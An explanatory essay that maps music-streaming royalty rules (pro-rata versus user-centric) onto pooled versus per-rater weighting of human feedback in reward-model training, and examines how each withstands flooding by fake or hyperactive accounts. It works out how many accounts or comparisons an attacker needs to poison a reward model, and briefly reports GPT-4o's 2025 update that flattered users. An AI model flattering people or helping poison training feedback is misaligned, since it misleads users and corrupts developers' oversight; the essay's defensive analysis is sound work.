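# Pooled and per-user aggregation of human feedback, and how each withstands flooding

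## The two ways of counting, in royalties and in feedback

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgement. People compare answers and pick the better one, a separate model (the reward model) learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater is any person or account that supplies these judgements. Some raters supply ten and others ten thousand, so a developer has to decide, on purpose or by default, whether to give equal weight to each judgement or to each rater. The choice also affects how much damage someone can do by flooding the system with ratings. Music streaming services have argued over the same choice for more than a decade, and the arithmetic there is easy to follow.

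Suppose two subscribers each pay 10 a month to a streaming service that keeps nothing for itself. One plays 10 tracks, all by artist X, and the other plays 90, all by artist Y. Under the pro-rata rule, the service pools the 20 and divides it by share of total streams, so X gets 2 and Y gets 18. Under the user-centric rule, the service divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played, so X and Y get 10 each. The example comes from *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023), which sets the fee at 1.

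Write $t_{ij}$ for the number of times subscriber $j$ played artist $i$, $T_j$ for everything subscriber $j$ played, $m$ for the number of subscribers and $f$ for the fee. Artist $i$ receives

$$R_i^{\text{pro-rata}} = mf\,\frac{\sum_j t_{ij}}{\sum_j T_j}, \qquad R_i^{\text{user-centric}} = \sum_j f\,\frac{t_{ij}}{T_j}.$$

If a third subscriber joins and plays X 5 times and Y 35 times, X receives about 3.2 out of 30 under pro-rata and 11.25 under user-centric, which is all of the first subscriber's fee plus an eighth of the third's.

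Under pro-rata in the two-subscriber case, 8 of the light listener's 10 went to an artist whom that listener never played. *Royalty Inequity* (Dimont, 2018) criticises pro-rata mainly for this cross-subsidy, since listeners pay a flat fee but services pay out by the stream. Dimont notes that Stephen King does not earn a new royalty each time someone reads *It*. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero favour the user-centric method, but they report a result by Alaei and colleagues that artists and the platform can both do better under pro-rata, for instance when a very popular artist's fans are also the heaviest listeners.

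Most platforms use pro-rata, according to *Anonymized risk sharing* (2022), but this may be changing. Deezer, a French service, says it now pays about a third of its royalties user-centrically and wants to pay all of them that way by the end of 2027, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Deezer veut changer la façon dont les artistes sont payés*. The major labels have not confirmed that date. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, considers the user-centric model fairer overall, according to Schlinger (2026) in *Deezer-CEO will bis Ende 2027 auf User Centric umstellen können*.

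Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero write both rules as a weighted sum of streams, $\sum_j w_j t_{ij}$, and divide the pot in proportion to it. Setting $w_j = 1$ for everyone gives pro-rata, and setting $w_j = 1/T_j$ gives user-centric. They prove that two mild conditions leave only weighted sums of this kind. The first is that if every listener plays one artist twice as often as another, the first artist's total is double. The second is that adding up countries gives the same totals as counting them together. If two listeners who played an artist equally often must also matter equally to that artist, only pro-rata remains. If instead every listener must matter equally overall, only user-centric remains. Neither rule is neutral, since choosing between them means choosing whether to treat streams or listeners equally.

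### The same sum inside a reward model

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the procedure that later work followed. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into comparisons, each of which is one rater's judgement that one response is better than another. Ranking four responses gives 6 comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

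To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the outcome of a contest from the strengths of the contestants. The reward model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

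Two options with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored option's chance to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 per cent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and the zero point can't be determined from comparisons.

Training adjusts the reward model to predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is about 0.31 when the model scores the winner one point above the loser and about 1.31 when it scores the winner one point below. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives code for this step that takes a plain average of the losses over comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the same average as a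 formula in their statistical survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Minimising the average is equivalent to minimising the sum, because the average is the sum divided by a constant.

Now group the terms by rater. Let rater $j$ have made $n_j$ comparisons, with losses $\ell_{j1}, \ell_{j2}$ and so on:

$$L = \sum_j w_j \sum_{k=1}^{n_j} \ell_{jk}.$$

The plain sum sets $w_j = 1$, so every comparison has equal weight and a rater's total weight is $n_j$. This is the pro-rata rule, called pooled aggregation here. Setting $w_j = 1/n_j$ gives every rater a total weight of 1, divided among that rater's comparisons. This is the user-centric rule, called per-rater normalization here. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero use the same weights for streams.

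Suppose the two subscribers are now raters comparing responses X and Y. The first compares them ten times and always chooses X, and the second compares them ninety times and always chooses Y. Pooled training minimises $-10\log\sigma(\Delta) - 90\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is now X's score minus Y's. The minimum is at $\sigma(\Delta) = 10/100$, so the reward model scores X about 2.2 points below Y and predicts that a rater will choose X one time in ten, the same fraction as X's share of the pro-rata pot. With per-rater normalization, the minimum is at $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/2$, so X and Y get equal scores.

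Log-loss penalises confident mistakes, but the minority still loses badly because the number of comparisons on each side determines where the scores settle. Each comparison pulls on the scores in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater rejected. At the pooled solution, each of the ten comparisons for X pulls with a force of 0.9 and each of the ninety for Y with a force of 0.1, so the two sides balance at 9 each.

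Developers already divide by a count in one place, the InstructGPT loss, which divides by the number of comparisons from each prompt. OpenAI did this because comparisons from one ranking are so similar that the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them in as separate data points. Without the division, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. But the formula has no term for the rater, so a contractor who ranked 1,000 prompts had ten times the weight of one who ranked 100. OpenAI also took no more than 200 prompts from any one user ID, but that limited the customers who wrote the prompts, not the contractors who judged the answers.

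Federated learning, in which many devices train one model without handing over their data, has the same two options under other names. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) describes weighting each device's update by its number of examples or weighting all devices uniformly. *Federated Automatic Differentiation* (2023) notes that weighting by examples works well for optimization, while some privacy methods need uniform weights because they make it easier to bound what any single participant can change. Such a bound is also useful for defending against flooding.

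The formula also allows other weights. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), for instance, proposes multiplying each rater's loss by a measure of how consistent that rater is.

| Music streaming | Human feedback |
|---|---|
| Listener | Rater |
| Stream | Comparison |
| Artist | Response, or the behaviour it displays |
| Royalty | Reward score |
| Pro-rata | Pooled aggregation |
| User-centric | Per-rater normalization |

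### Two ways to flood

Flooding means shifting an aggregate by sheer volume. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) recounts a case from music of each of the two main kinds. In the first, the band Vulfpeck released *Sleepify*, an album of silent tracks, and asked fans to stream it while they slept. The accounts belonged to real people, and the extra volume came from how much each one streamed. In the second, Michael Smith uploaded AI-generated songs, had thousands of bot accounts play them, and was arrested. The extra volume came from the number of accounts, and each could stream little enough to escape notice.

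The feedback example has 100 honest raters who make 20 comparisons each. The table gives the share of total weight that an attacker gains by each of three methods.

| Attack | Comparisons added | Attacker's share, pooled | Attacker's share, per-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account with 2,000 comparisons | 2,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 accounts with 20 each | 2,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 accounts with 1 each | 100 | 4.8% | 50% |

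Per-rater normalization removes almost all of a single busy account's extra influence. It gives no protection against many accounts, and in the last row it makes the problem much worse, because a fake account that submits one comparison has as much weight as an honest person who submitted twenty. The attacker is now limited by the number of accounts they control rather than the number of comparisons they can submit.

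The busy account in the top row might also belong to an honest rater. A contractor who works full time will produce far more comparisons than one who works an afternoon a week, and $n_j$ alone doesn't distinguish that contractor from a script. Pooled aggregation gives both of them great influence, and per-rater normalization takes it from both. When the rater is honest, normalization wastes information, since 2,000 careful comparisons contain much more of it than 20. A developer who wants to preserve the contractor's influence but limit the attacker's needs evidence beyond the count.

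Flooding would not be much of a worry with 40 contractors screened by OpenAI, but feedback no longer comes only from such teams. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI disclosed that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people, and judged that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI reported no attack, and these clicks rate a single response rather than compare two, but the episode shows that clicks from ordinary users can be used in training.

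### Weight is separate from scale

"Normalizing" raters can also mean scale normalization, which makes scores comparable between raters who use the scale differently. This is separate from how much each rater counts. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, a harsh rater might give two answers 30 and 50, while a generous rater gives the same answers 80 and 90, even though both agree about which is better.

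*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits each rater a slope (how far the rater stretches or compresses the scale) and an offset (how high the rater starts), and pulls both towards the average, most strongly for raters with little data. On PRISM, a public collection of conversations that about 1,500 people rated, this cut the error in predicting a rater's own scores by 8.58 per cent compared with using one correction for everybody. Accuracy at predicting which of two responses a rater prefers stayed at 68.34 per cent, because stretching or shifting a scale does not change the order of the items on it.

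Raj's method also doesn't change the underlying reward model, which is trained on pooled comparisons, so an account that had flooded those comparisons would keep all the weight it had gained. When a developer averages raw scores, scale normalization limits the influence of a rater who gives only 0s and 100s, but it doesn't reduce the extra weight a rater gains by submitting a thousand times.

### How far the comparison with royalties goes

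The two sets of weights match exactly. Everything beyond that is an analogy and has to be tested on reward models before anyone relies on it. The analogy could fail in at least three places.

The most obvious difference between royalties and feedback is money. A fake subscriber pays a fee, and under user-centric royalties the account can direct only that fee. In Yu's model, a fake account costs more than the subscription, so the fraud loses money. A rating account may be free, and it adds no money to a pot. Raters share one reward model, so adding 100 accounts to an existing 100, all with equal weight, halves the influence of the original accounts.

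In music streaming, playing time limits how many streams one account can generate. If a play counts after 30 seconds, an account that never stops can reach 89,280 streams in a month, as Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero calculate. A script that clicks through comparisons has no such limit unless the developer imposes one.

The last difference is that a stream pays one artist, while a comparison raises the score of one response and lowers the score of another. A comparison can also change the scores of responses no rater saw, because the reward model applies the same learned parameters to every text. In the X and Y example above, where everyone judges the same pair, an attacker's share of the weight equals their share of the outcome. With thousands of different prompts, the attacker's effect could be smaller than that share or much larger, depending on which comparisons they choose and how many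 honest raters judged responses to the same or similar prompts.

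## What the royalty debate proved about fraud

The case of Michael Smith, who used bots to stream AI-generated songs, has become the standard example in research on royalty fraud. Prosecutors charged him in 2024. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, calls it the first US conviction of its kind and reports that Smith agreed to return $8 million. His lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected any artist or songwriter. Pro-rata payment spreads the loss in small amounts across everyone else in the pool, which makes it easy to overlook.

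The indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024) alleged more than $10 million in fraudulent royalties. According to the indictment, Smith bought email addresses in bulk, registered accounts under invented names and usually paid for family plans, which cost less per account than individual ones. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. In October 2017 he emailed himself a breakdown showing 1,040 bot accounts that could each stream about 636 songs a day. He estimated royalties of half a cent per stream, which came to $3,307 a day, or $1.2 million a year.

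Each account therefore earned $3.18 a day by playing a song every two and a quarter minutes, round the clock. If a subscription cost $10 a month, which Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero give as typical, an account earned back its monthly fee in a little over three days. Smith put $1.3 million of the royalties onto debit cards that paid for more accounts.

He also spread the streams across many songs, because a song with a billion plays would have attracted attention. In 2018 he told two associates that they needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around the platforms' anti-fraud policies, and an AI music company was soon supplying thousands a week. A distributor warned him about suspicious streams that year, and a streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. He denied everything, and the scheme ran until 2024.

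### Why a bot earns more than its fee

Smith's accounts paid their subscriptions like anyone else's. The profit came from the royalty formula. Suppose $n$ listeners each pay a fee of 1 and play $A$ streams on average, and the platform passes on a fraction $\alpha$ of its revenue to artists. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) puts that fraction at around 65 to 70 per cent, so take $\alpha = 0.7$. Now one more account joins and plays the attacker's songs $s$ times. Under pro-rata the attacker receives

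$$\alpha (n+1)\,\frac{s}{nA+s} \approx \alpha\,\frac{s}{A} \quad \text{when } n \text{ is large.}$$

The account costs 1, so it makes a profit once $s$ exceeds $A/\alpha$, about 1.43 times average listening, which is less than an ordinary enthusiast plays.

Smith's figures fit the formula. If $7 of each $10 monthly fee goes to artists and a stream earns half a cent, the average listener must play 1,400 streams a month and a bot breaks even at 2,000. His bots could each play about 19,000, nearly fourteen times the average, and earned about nine and a half times their fees. These numbers are rough (the half cent was Smith's estimate, and family plans cost less than $10 per account), but the margin is too wide for a better estimate to change the conclusion.

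Fraud is a worse problem on a small platform. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) considers $n$ listeners who play one song each and a single fake listener who plays $n$. The fake listener accounts for half of all streams and so determines where half the pot goes. With 1,000 honest listeners, a fraudster who pays a fee of 1 receives about 350.

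### Conditions that rule out a profit

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero proposed a formal condition called click-fraud-proofness, which requires that when one listener changes what they play, no artist's payment changes by more than that listener's fee. User-centric payment satisfies this condition, but pro-rata payment doesn't. They had in mind cases like Vulfpeck's silent album. They argue that a platform should pay for such streams because it can't tell whether anybody is listening, but that an artist shouldn't earn more from one fan's streams than the fan pays.

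The condition applies to one artist at a time, but Smith released his songs under a long list of invented artist names, such as "Calm Baseball" and "Camel Edible". A rule could satisfy click-fraud-proofness while giving each of a hundred such names an extra nine tenths of a fee. Ghosh and colleagues therefore define their conditions for any set of artists taken together.

A rule is fraud-proof, in their terms, if adding $k$ fake listeners never raises the payment to any set of artists by more than $k$ fees. This condition covers the Smith case. It's enough to check it for a single fake listener, because $k$ accounts can be added one at a time, and if each raises the payment by at most one fee, the total increase is at most $k$ fees.

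Bribery-proofness requires that if $k$ existing listeners change what they play, no set of artists gains more than $k$ fees. This matters where strict sign-up checks make fake accounts hard to create, because an artist can still offer to pay real subscribers' fees in return for their streams. Despite the similarity of the two conditions, Ghosh and colleagues construct rules that satisfy each without the other for any platform that keeps a cut.

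Their last condition, Sybil-proofness, concerns fake artists, although in most of computer security a Sybil is a fake user. A rule is Sybil-proof if an artist who splits into several names gets the same total payment as before, provided each listener's streams to those names add up to the same number as before the split. The counterpart in feedback would be a response that someone enters several times in slightly different words. Protection against fake raters corresponds to fraud-proofness.

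| Rule | How it divides the money | Fraud-proof | Bribery-proof | Sybil-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | One pot, by share of all streams | No | No | Yes |
| User-centric | Each fee, by share of that listener's streams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UserEq | Each fee, equally among the artists that listener played | Yes | Yes | No |
| ScaledUserProp | Pro-rata with a ceiling on each listener | Yes | Yes | Yes |

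UserEq obviously fails the last test. If a listener plays two artists, each gets half of what that listener contributes. If one artist splits into two names and the listener plays all three names, those two names together get two thirds.

User-centric and UserEq pass the fraud and bribery tests because both are user-additive, meaning that the platform could work out each listener's payments separately and then add them up. A new listener adds $\alpha$ to the total paid to artists without changing the payments from other listeners, so no set of artists can gain more than $\alpha$, which is at most 1. Bribing a listener is equivalent to removing them and then adding them back with new habits. Removing them can't raise any artist's payment, and adding them back can't raise the total for any set of artists by more than $\alpha$. This proof holds however the rule divides an individual fee.

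The same separation protects honest listeners. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero propose that the artists played by any group of listeners should together receive at least what the group paid. In their model, where the platform keeps nothing, user-centric payment guarantees this and pro-rata payment doesn't.

Ghosh and colleagues show that giving every listener equal weight isn't enough to stop fraud. They examined eight rules that first scale each listener's streams to add up to 1 and then combine the listeners in different ways. One takes the average, which is the user-centric rule. The other seven, including the median, the maximum and the geometric mean, fail all three conditions. Under the median, for example, if 50 listeners play only X and 51 play only Y, the median listener gives X nothing and Y gets the whole pot. Adding one fake listener who plays only X makes it 51 each, and X then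 gets half the pot. At $\alpha = 0.7$, that is about 36 fees in return for paying one. Statisticians like the median because a few extreme values can't move it far, but that protection fails when opinion is evenly split between two extremes.

### Catching the cheats instead

A platform might prefer to keep pro-rata and look for the fraudsters. Ghosh and colleagues asked how hard that search is. They look for suspicious artists rather than heavy listeners, since some people do have music on all day. For a set of artists and a group of listeners, they take the amount by which the artists' earnings would have fallen if the group had never subscribed, and subtract the group's fees. The largest result over all possible groups is the artists' "potentially suspicious profit", and the platform wants to find a small set of artists for which it is high. Without a size limit, the search would mostly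 turn up honest artists with devoted fans. Checking artists one at a time could miss a fraudster who spreads the streams over several names, as Smith did.

They prove that this problem is NP-hard. No known method solves every instance without the running time exploding as the platform grows, and most computer scientists think none exists.

The NP-hardness result is weaker evidence against pro-rata than it sounds, because it describes the worst case. A platform can notice accounts that never stop playing without finding the mathematically best set of suspects. A distributor and a streaming service both noticed Smith. But he continued for about five years after they did, and a high suspicious profit wouldn't have proved fraud by itself, because a band with a few thousand obsessive fans would have one too.

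### Equal pay per stream

The main attraction of pro-rata is that every stream earns the same. Under user-centric, streams can earn very different amounts. At $\alpha = 0.7$, a listener who plays one song once in a month gives that artist 0.7 of a fee for the stream, while a listener who plays 1,000 songs gives 0.0007 for each. Ghosh and colleagues prove that no compromise that keeps this gap within some limit can be fraud-proof or bribery-proof, however generous the limit.

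The argument uses two artists and one bot. Suppose the platform promises that no artist will ever earn more than $k$ times as much per stream as another. Artist Y has $S$ streams and artist X has $S/4k$. Even at the best rate allowed, X earns at most a quarter of what Y earns, and so at most a fifth of the pot. Now the bot opens one new account and plays X $3kS$ times. Even at the worst rate allowed, X earns at least three times as much as Y, and so at least three quarters of the pot. One subscription has moved more than half of the pot, which is more than the subscription fee on any platform with more than a few subscribers.

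So treating streams alike conflicts with limiting what one account can do. A better formula won't remove this conflict, although the argument assumes that a bot can play unlimited streams without anyone deleting them.

### A ceiling at the fee

Ghosh and colleagues propose a rule, ScaledUserProp, that stays close to pro-rata without being open to fraud. Write $s_i$ for listener $i$'s total streams. The listener directs

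$$\min(\gamma s_i,\ 1)$$

to artists, in proportion to what that listener played. The platform chooses $\gamma$ so that these amounts add up to the usual pot, $\alpha n$. A listener's influence therefore grows with their listening until it reaches the fee they paid, and then it stops. In effect the platform takes most of its cut from light listeners and none from the heaviest.

Four listeners each pay 1 and play 10, 20, 30 and 40 streams respectively. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the pot is 2.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.03. The table gives the amount each listener directs.

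| Streams | Pro-rata | User-centric | ScaledUserProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

If the last listener leaves the music on and reaches 400 streams, that listener directs 2.43 of the 2.80 under pro-rata. The other two columns don't change.

The ceiling starts to bind exactly where a bot would start to make a profit. As long as nobody reaches it, $\gamma$ equals $\alpha/A$ and the rule is pro-rata. A listener then directs $\alpha s/A$, the same expression as a bot's earnings in the earlier calculation. This reaches 1 at $s = A/\alpha$, which is 35.7 streams in the example. Once somebody goes over, $\gamma$ has to rise slightly to keep the pot full, which lowers the ceiling, here to 33.3. At $\alpha = 1$ every listener has to direct a full fee to fill the pot, so the rule becomes user-centric.

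"Fraud-proof" means only that the attacker can't profit, and the two rules differ here in a way the table of conditions doesn't show. Under the user-centric rule, a bot returns 0.7 of its fee to the attacker and takes nothing from other artists. Under ScaledUserProp, a bot that plays enough to reach the ceiling returns the whole fee, so it costs its owner nothing. The platform still keeps its 30 per cent overall, so the missing 0.3 comes from artists whom lighter listeners play. This difference doesn't matter to someone like Smith, who needed a profit, but it matters a good deal if the attacker wants the streams for some other reason.

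Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero had already suggested weights with an upper limit, and their example shows why the level of that limit matters. Listeners with fewer than 20 streams have a weight of 1, the weight then rises in proportion to streams, and it stays at 3 for anyone above 60. If most listeners play fewer than 20 streams, a bot that plays 60 directs about three times the average amount, or 2.1 fees at $\alpha = 0.7$, so the fraud is still profitable.

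Ghosh and colleagues applied the fraud-proof rules to a public dataset of 27 billion listening events from about 583,000 people and 439,000 artists to see how the rules treat real artists. They compared pay for the 100 artists earning the most per stream and the 100 earning the least with what pro-rata would have paid them. ScaledUserProp kept pay per stream closest to equal, especially when $\alpha$ was not close to 1, and UserEq did worst. Most of the improvement came from the highest rates, which ScaledUserProp cut sharply even when the platform passed on more than 90 per cent of its revenue. The lowest rates rose only gradually as $\alpha$ fell. Rates tended to be highest for artists with infrequent listeners and lowest for artists with devoted ones.

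In simulated data with 10,000 listeners and 1,000 artists, the gaps were much smaller, and user-centric and UserEq gave almost the same results. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulation, in which no artist attracts mainly heavy or mainly light listeners. Both tests measured how evenly the rules pay and did not include an attack, so the argument that the rules stop fraud rests on the proofs.

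### The case for keeping pro-rata

The proofs allow a fake listener to play any number of streams, and Yu considers that unrealistic. Platforms do delete suspicious streams. In Yu's model each fake account costs $c$ fees, with $c$ above 1 because somebody has to set it up and run it, and it can generate at most $q$ streams before the platform notices. Artists decide how many fake accounts to buy. Honesty is the best choice for every artist, whatever the others do, exactly when

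$$q \le A\left(1 + \frac{c-\alpha}{\alpha(1-d)}\right),$$

where $d$ is the smallest artist's share of real streams. For an artist with almost no real streams this simplifies to $q \le cA/\alpha$. It is the break-even point from before, with the full cost of a fake account in place of the fee. If an account costs 1.2 fees and $\alpha = 0.7$, pro-rata is safe as long as the platform catches every bot that plays more than about 1.7 times the average.

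Besides changing the royalty rule, a platform can therefore improve detection, which lowers $q$, or check identities, which raises $c$. Both are sensible, but the target is demanding because a bot at 1.7 times average listening looks like a keen fan. By the rough estimate above, Smith's accounts were playing at nearly fourteen times the average.

When detection falls short, Yu proves that there is a single equilibrium, in which the smallest artists cheat and the bigger ones stay honest. Fraud then limits itself. Each fake stream dilutes the value of all streams, until another bot is no longer worth its cost. The ratio of total streams to real ones can't exceed

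$$V = \frac{\alpha\,(q-A)}{A\,(c-\alpha)}.$$

This is less reassuring than Yu takes it to be. With the same costs as before and bots that can stream three times as much as the average listener without being caught, $V$ is 2.8, which allows up to 1.8 fake streams for every real one. At ten times the average, the limit is 11.6 fake streams for every real one. On a large platform that anyone can join, the actual ratio can come close to these limits.

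Yu also points out that fraud can raise the income of the lowest-paid artist, and is in that sense fairer than honesty. This happens because the lowest-paid artists in the model are the ones who cheat. The model assumes that everyone maximises income, so it doesn't consider small artists who stay honest, who would lose income.

A more practical suggestion of Yu's is to blend the two rules. If a platform pays a fraction $\theta$ of royalties pro-rata and the rest user-centrically, the safe limit for a small artist becomes

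$$q \le A\left(1 + \frac{c-\alpha}{\theta\alpha}\right).$$

A platform that can't catch bots below three times average listening could still pay about 36 per cent of royalties pro-rata without making fraud worthwhile. As the pro-rata share $\theta$ approaches zero, the amount of listening per bot that can safely go undetected rises without bound, because user-centric payment needs no detection.

Other arguments for pro-rata have nothing to do with fraud. Alaei and colleagues studied which artists each rule can keep on the platform. They found that when the heaviest listeners favour one very popular artist, the platform might not even be profitable under user-centric. In Lei's model, artists choose how good to make their music. According to Yu, pro-rata can then be both more efficient and fairer from the listeners' point of view, although Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero note that the model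 has only two artists. They also cite an estimate that a switch to user-centric at Spotify would shift nearly €170 million a year, mostly from mainstream to niche genres.

Under user-centric payment, an artist can also gain a fan and earn less, as Ghosh and colleagues show with a small example. One listener plays X once and Y twice, and another plays X nine times. Y gets two thirds of the first listener's contribution. If one of Y's streams had come from the second listener instead, Y would have the same number of streams and two fans rather than one, but would earn less: half of the first listener's contribution and a tenth of the second's. The second listener plays so much that each stream is worth very little. Under per-user aggregation, a response would likewise get less weight if its support came from busier raters.

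None of this refutes the fraud proofs. Alaei et al. and Lei show that a platform could have good reasons to accept some exposure to fraud, and Yu shows how much detection it would then need.

### What platforms have done

SoundCloud moved to user-centric payments in 2021, according to Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero. Deezer has moved about a third of the way to the same system. If Deezer blended the two methods across all artists, and each fake account cost 1.2 subscription fees, Yu's formula would put the safe limit at about 2.1 times average listening instead of 1.7. That is a modest gain, and most of the protection would require a full switch.

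Spotify kept pro-rata but announced at the end of 2023 that a track would earn royalties only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the past year. Yu argues that this minimum does little against fraud and could make it worse. Cheats would exceed a low minimum anyway. If the minimum is slightly higher than the level they would have chosen, they buy just enough extra streams to qualify, and every artist, including the cheats, ends up worse off. Yu does not analyze very high minimums, because they would also cut off honest artists who depend on the income.

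Yu's model treats each track as a separate artist, so it doesn't capture someone who owns hundreds of thousands of tracks and can choose how to spread streams across them. The minimum seems to be no obstacle for such a person. At the rate in Smith's 2017 email, his bots would have produced about 241 million streams a year, enough for 241,000 tracks to reach 1,000 each. Each track would get fewer than three plays a day, which would hardly look suspicious.

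Ghosh and colleagues mention that Spotify issues fines when it judges too many of an artist's streams to be fake. These fines raise the expected cost of using a bot, much as an identity check does.

### Where the proofs stop applying to feedback

Fraud-proofness compares what an attacker gains with what the attacker pays. Raters usually pay nothing, and some are paid. With a fee of zero, fraud-proofness would require that an extra account gain its owner nothing, and only a system that ignored new accounts could meet that requirement. The closest case in music is the free tier, where listeners hear advertisements instead of paying. Ghosh and colleagues leave that case for future work and expect it to need different conditions.

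The proof for user-additive rules also fails at an earlier step when applied to raters. It relies on each new listener bringing new money and so taking nothing from anyone else. A new rater instead dilutes the others' influence, even when all raters have equal weight. User-centric royalties protect honest artists from bots, but the same weights may not protect a reward model. The protection against bribery carries over better because bribery doesn't change the number of raters. If $k$ out of $n$ equally weighted raters sell their votes, the buyer controls only $k/n$ of the weight.

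Even in music, user-centric payment makes fraud unprofitable but not impossible. At $10 an account, 10,000 bots would cost $100,000 a month and return $70,000. Smith, who paid for accounts out of royalties, could not have sustained this. Had he started with 10,000 accounts and reinvested everything, he could have afforded 7,000 the next month and only 138 after a year. But Cooke notes that some people inflate streams to make a track look more popular than it is, and they can treat the $30,000 monthly loss as a marketing expense.

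An attacker who floods a reward model has no royalties to collect and is likely to seek a return elsewhere. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products, or a political group that wants it to take a side, expects to spend money to gain that influence. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on how much the influence is worth to them. A weighting rule can't limit that value and can only determine how many accounts or comparisons they need.

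The argument about equal pay per stream applies to feedback better than the others do, because the fee enters only at the last step. Suppose a developer gives all comparisons roughly equal weight, with none weighing more than $k$ times as much as another. If honest raters have made $T$ comparisons, an attacker who submits $s$ comparisons from a single account holds at least $s/(s+kT)$ of the total weight. With $T = 2{,}000$ and $k = 5$, that account is guaranteed at least half the weight once it has submitted 10,000 comparisons, which a script can do in an afternoon. A larger $k$ raises the number of comparisons needed for that guarantee, but the attacker can still reach it unless something also limits the account's total.

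## Pooled training and whose preferences it learns

Even without flooding, a reward model trained on pooled, honest feedback mostly learns the preferences of the people who rated most. This does no harm if those people want the same things as everyone else.

Suppose 100 raters compare responses X and Y, and 60 of them always choose X while 40 always choose Y. If everyone makes 20 comparisons, X wins 60 per cent whether we count comparisons or raters. If the people who prefer Y make 60 comparisons each, X wins only 1,200 out of 3,600, and the reward model scores Y higher even though most raters prefer X. Y scores higher whenever its supporters each make more than one and a half times as many comparisons as X's supporters.

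### When activity and opinion go together

Let rater $j$ make $n_j$ comparisons and choose X in a fraction $p_j$ of them. Then

$$\frac{\sum_j n_j p_j}{\sum_j n_j} = \bar p + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_j, p_j)}{\bar n}.$$

The left side is X's share of all comparisons, which pooled training learns. On the right, $\bar p$ is the plain average over raters, which per-rater normalization learns, and $\bar n$ is the average number of comparisons per rater. The covariance is positive if raters who make more comparisons like X more than other raters do, negative if they like it less, and zero if activity and opinion are unrelated. In the example, $\bar p$ is 0.6 and the last term is about −0.27, so X's share is a third.

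The identity also holds if each rater's average loss replaces $p_j$, and in that form it applies to any reward model and any mix of prompts. Training can lower the pooled loss by fitting raters who make many comparisons better and those who make few worse. This matters most where the two groups judge similar prompts. If one rater judges only code and another only poetry, a reward model that can distinguish code from poetry can fit both raters' preferences, however many comparisons each has made.

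Statisticians call this problem informative cluster size. A cluster is a set of measurements that belong together, such as one patient's teeth or one rater's comparisons, and its size is informative when it is related to what the researcher is measuring. People with very bad teeth have often lost some, so an average over teeth looks healthier than an average over patients. *Marginal Analyses of Clustered Data When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Williamson, Datta and Satten, 2003) gives a method for such data. According to *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, it recovers the average over clusters by weighting each cluster's contribution by one over its size, which is the $1/n_j$ weight in per-rater normalization.

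Which average is correct depends on the question. Pavlou, Seaman and Copas (2013), in *An Examination of a Method for Marginal Inference*, say that the unweighted version describes the population of all members and the weighted version describes a typical member of a typical cluster. Medical researchers who randomise whole clinics have the same choice. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guide to such trials, accepts both an average over patients and an average over clinics, depending on what the researchers want to know.

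A developer could reasonably want the pooled average. If all users rate the same share of their conversations, it is an average over conversations, and a company may care most about how the typical conversation goes. But that share can differ between users, since someone who rates every answer may not chat any more than someone who never rates. Neither pooled nor per-user averaging includes people who never rate anything.

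### A few people do most of the rating

A few users giving most of the ratings doesn't by itself bias the average. If a tenth of X's supporters and a tenth of Y's supporters do nearly all the rating, and those raters are equally active, the two sides still balance. But the more unequal users' activity is, the more any link between activity and opinion can bias the average, and activity in the known datasets is very unequal.

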